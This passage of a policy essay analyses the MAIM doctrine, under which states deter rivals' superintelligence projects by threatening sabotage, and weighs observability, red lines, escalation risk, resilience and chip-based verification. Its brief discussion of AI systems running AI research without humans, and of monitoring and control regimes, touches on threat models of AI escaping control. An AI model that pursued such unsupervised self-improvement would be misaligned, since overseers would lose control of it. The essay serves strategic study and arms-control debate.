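| What triggers it | Missile launches, which satellites can see | Research progress, which outsiders have to infer |
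| How certain it is | Very likely, if enough weapons survive | Doubtful, because sabotage may fail and leaders may not dare |
| What a state loses by waiting | Little, if its second strike is secure | Possibly its last chance to act |

The last row shows the most worrying difference. A government relying on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it is in much the same position as a government with vulnerable missiles that must decide whether to launch on warning.

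Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation dependable, including a clear trigger, certainty about who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test, because MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A company that expects its training run to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure.

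They are right about retaliation but only partly right about attribution. Anonymous sabotage can make a project more expensive, but the victim may mistake it for a technical fault and cannot learn from the attack which limit it has crossed. A government that wants its rival to stop one kind of research and continue another has to tell the rival that it is the one making the threat.

"Preemption" is also a generous term for sabotage under MAIM. Strategists usually reserve it for striking an enemy who is about to attack, whereas MAIM targets an enemy who would be too strong later. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Years of sabotage and bombing delayed that programme but did not keep the peace, and Iran, unlike China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

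### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear precedents for lessons about governing AI. A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which Minval published in Russian translation, accepts that both technologies are powerful, hard to control and can be used for good or harm. But it argues that inspectors can track uranium and plutonium much more easily than the ingredients of AI, and that AI spreads through almost every part of the economy. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

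The essay also questions how well nuclear controls worked. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and only nine have it today, but treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit. Of 14 countries the essay describes, South Korea, Taiwan, Libya, Iraq and Syria lost or gave up their programmes under outside pressure or attack. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stopped for their own reasons, such as cost or a change of government. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons and kept them.

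This record is a better guide to MAIM than the Cold War standoff, because MAIM is meant to stop a state from acquiring a technology rather than from using it. The record is discouraging because all five countries that gave way to outside pressure were much weaker than the states pressing them, and none had nuclear weapons. Nobody has used sabotage to make a nuclear-armed great power give up a technology it badly wanted.

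Private ownership also makes deterrence more difficult. A workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) notes that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI research. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few chief executives to release AI models that could harm millions. A Chinese threat to sabotage an American project would have to influence both the company and the government. The company might ignore the threat, expecting the government to protect it, and the government might not know how close the company was to triggering sabotage.

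AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison draws too much attention to weapons and too little to AI's economic uses. This is also a practical problem for MAIM, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model one month may run a hospital's software the next, whereas a missile silo has only one purpose.

### Whether a rival could see the bid coming

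Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) names four obstacles to watching a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are visible but are poor measures of how good the AI is, because better algorithms can make up for less hardware. Progress can come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. The work may be spread across dozens of sites belonging to many companies. And the spying needed to monitor a project is hard to tell from spying meant to steal it.

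DeepSeek's R1 model is Arnold's best evidence that a state can underestimate a rival's progress in AI. Its quality surprised American officials in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. A rival could also make the opposite mistake. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and American officials mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence.

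A hypothetical example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of them a secret bid for dominance. If intelligence agencies correctly flag a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary project 10 per cent of the time, they will on average flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects. If every flagged project were attacked, about two out of three attacks would hit a harmless one.

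Arnold also describes a spiral of fear. If each side thinks the other will strike once it suspects a breakthrough, each has reason to strike sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think openness and agreed steps of escalation would reduce that danger.

Their answer works if governments would sabotage each other anyway. The lack of known attacks so far suggests that many would hesitate, and a doctrine that made sabotage more acceptable might reduce that hesitation. Hendrycks and Khoja want norms to shift in that direction. The objection therefore remains reasonable until the inspections exist. With them in place, MAIM could be safer than an uncontrolled race.

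Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect. The state could instead threaten something else its rival values, such as ordinary data centres or industry, until the rival let inspectors in. That would be compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

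### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested one clear limit, that states should not let thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. He expects such a recursion to take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and respond.

Abecassis thinks this limit comes too late. The change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them is gradual, so a company could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A model built to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research. Developers can improve a finished model in ways they did not foresee when training it, and a foreign government would know less than they do.

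Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining "sufficiently", and no enemy has blacked out the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" are also vague, and they still affect what people do.

Vagueness is less of a problem in these examples than it would be in AI. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a judge can decide afterwards what was reasonable. With AI research, the two governments may disagree about whether anything has happened at all, and there is no judge to settle it. The acceleration Amodei reported supports Abecassis here, because the companies have moved some way towards the limit and no government has identified a month in which they should have stopped.

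Abecassis would move the limit much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the number held in one place. Inspectors could count the chips, and a state would have years rather than weeks to respond. But such a limit would also hold back harmless and useful AI, and it would change MAIM from a threat against the last step of a race into something close to a ban on entering it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

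Sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial, and Abecassis doubts that it would work well enough. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can resume from the last undamaged copy. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI companies use different kinds of hardware at many sites, and an operator who notices an attack can switch off the power.

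Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Iran showed during its war with the United States that data centres are exposed to attack. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and put some American military systems out of action. But those attacks came during a war already under way, and they hit sites in the Persian Gulf, not in the United States.

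Even effective sabotage may not deter a state that expects to gain a great deal. Suppose that winning would be worth 100 and the project costs 5. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, trying is still worthwhile when

(1 − s) × 100 > 5, or s < 95%.

The saboteur must therefore succeed more than 19 times in 20. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the threat gives it little extra reason to give up. If failure also brought punishment worth 100, a 48 per cent chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter. But the rival would then be threatening targets far beyond the project, with a much greater risk of war.

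In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects in secret. Both countries slow down but don't stop, even after missile strikes. A few exercises are weak evidence, but the outcome is plausible. Even if sabotage gave each year's attempt a 90 per cent chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only 35 per cent.

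Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but a much weaker defence of the original claim that states would not dare to attempt dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney's objection about escalation is the hardest to answer. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative still. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is itself aggression, that sabotage is self-defence, and that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured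 destruction absurd too. Governments may come to share this view, but until both sides do, a country whose data centres are attacked will probably regard the attack as the start of a war.

### When a state would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways in which fear of AGI could lead to a preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. A RAND report on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.

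A leader would have to hold several of these beliefs at once, which helps to explain the low estimate. Let b be the chance that a rival's project leads to domination, s the chance that an attack prevents this, and e the chance that the attack causes a nuclear war. If domination and nuclear war would be equally bad, and other costs are small, attacking makes sense only when

bs > e.

| | Chance of domination without an attack (b) | Chance that the attack stops it (s) | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war (e) |
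|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing data centres | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Secret cyberattack | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Secret cyberattack, sceptical leader | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

A leader might put the risk of nuclear war at more than 10 per cent for bombing China and much less than 2 per cent for a hidden cyberattack, though these numbers are invented. Small, repeated acts of sabotage are therefore more likely than air strikes, which agrees with the tabletop exercises. But small acts only cause delay, so the defenders of MAIM also need the rarer and more violent steps to be believable.

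Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The leading state would probably know better what AGI could do, and its AI might help it attack at less risk. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which the trailing state restrains the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a state whose threats failed to stop the leader would then have to worry about an attack on its own project. The United States had the same motive during its nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not act on it, which offers some reassurance.

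### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sets out three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project by hardening its buildings, hiding them or ensuring that work can continue after some are lost. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure its rivals, through openness or shared technology, so that leaving the project alone looks better than attacking it.

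A state can credibly threaten to retaliate for a missile strike, but not for a fire, software fault or engineer's death that might have been an accident. Mueller thinks this uncertainty about who was responsible weakens threats of punishment in the very cases where sabotage is most likely.

Protecting AI projects conflicts with MAIM, which needs them to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Stronger missile silos can make a nuclear rivalry safer, but the effect of a stronger data centre is more ambiguous. It protects both the economy and a bid for dominance from attack, and a rival cannot tell which the owner intends. Leaving everything exposed is no solution either, since thieves, terrorists and third countries could exploit the same weaknesses.

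Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States would harden and conceal its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, but it would also give China every reason to believe that the United States wanted one.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and keep operating. Nuclear planners use "ride out" to mean absorbing an attack before deciding how to respond. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience is valuable against a rival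 whose lead would be modest or brief, but it protects much less against a decisive advantage, so Mazarr's proposal depends heavily on mutual restraint.

### Hardware guarantees and the limits of arms control

The United States could reassure China without giving up AI. China's greatest fear is that American AI will help to disarm it, so the United States could try to prove that its AI is not doing this. A promise alone would do little to reassure China, and engineers have proposed building part of the proof into the chips.

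The simplest version checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Hendrycks and Khoja include such location checks among the measures that could support MAIM.

A more ambitious version adds a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that reveals tampering. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described this design in 2025 as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The processor could block the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size, or let it run only models that both governments had examined. If those models could not search for submarines or break into command networks, each side would have some evidence that the other's data centres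 were not being used against its nuclear deterrent.

The evidence would be incomplete. A chip can measure how much calculation it is doing far more easily than it can identify the purpose, and software that spots lorries in satellite images for a transport company can also spot missile launchers. Older chips would lack the processor. If a state had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98 per cent, the other 200,000 would be about as many as the largest AI clusters held in 2025. Those chips would matter less if a bid for superintelligence needed several million, and more if better algorithms reduced the number needed.

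Both sides would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China, and the company denied there were any. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to accept an American-made guarantee processor that they could not take apart, so the two countries would probably need a shared design that each could inspect and manufacture.

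Even with better tools, ordinary arms control would run into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors could not separate military from civilian AI without seeing too many secrets. Nuclear weapons programmes mostly avoid this problem because they need special plants that have few other uses.

Vaynman and Volpe propose changing the technology instead of limiting it. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military AI to look different from civilian AI, through distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety rules. Companies would have reason to join, since governments might pay more for certified systems, help with the cost of certification and shut others out of their markets.

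The plan could help with drones or targeting software, which armies buy as separate products. It is less suited to the project MAIM is meant to stop. A company training a general model for millions of customers would label it civilian in good faith, and might find only afterwards that it could also locate missile launchers. The cartel would then have to decide whether to relabel a product already in use throughout the economy, and Washington and Beijing would want different answers.
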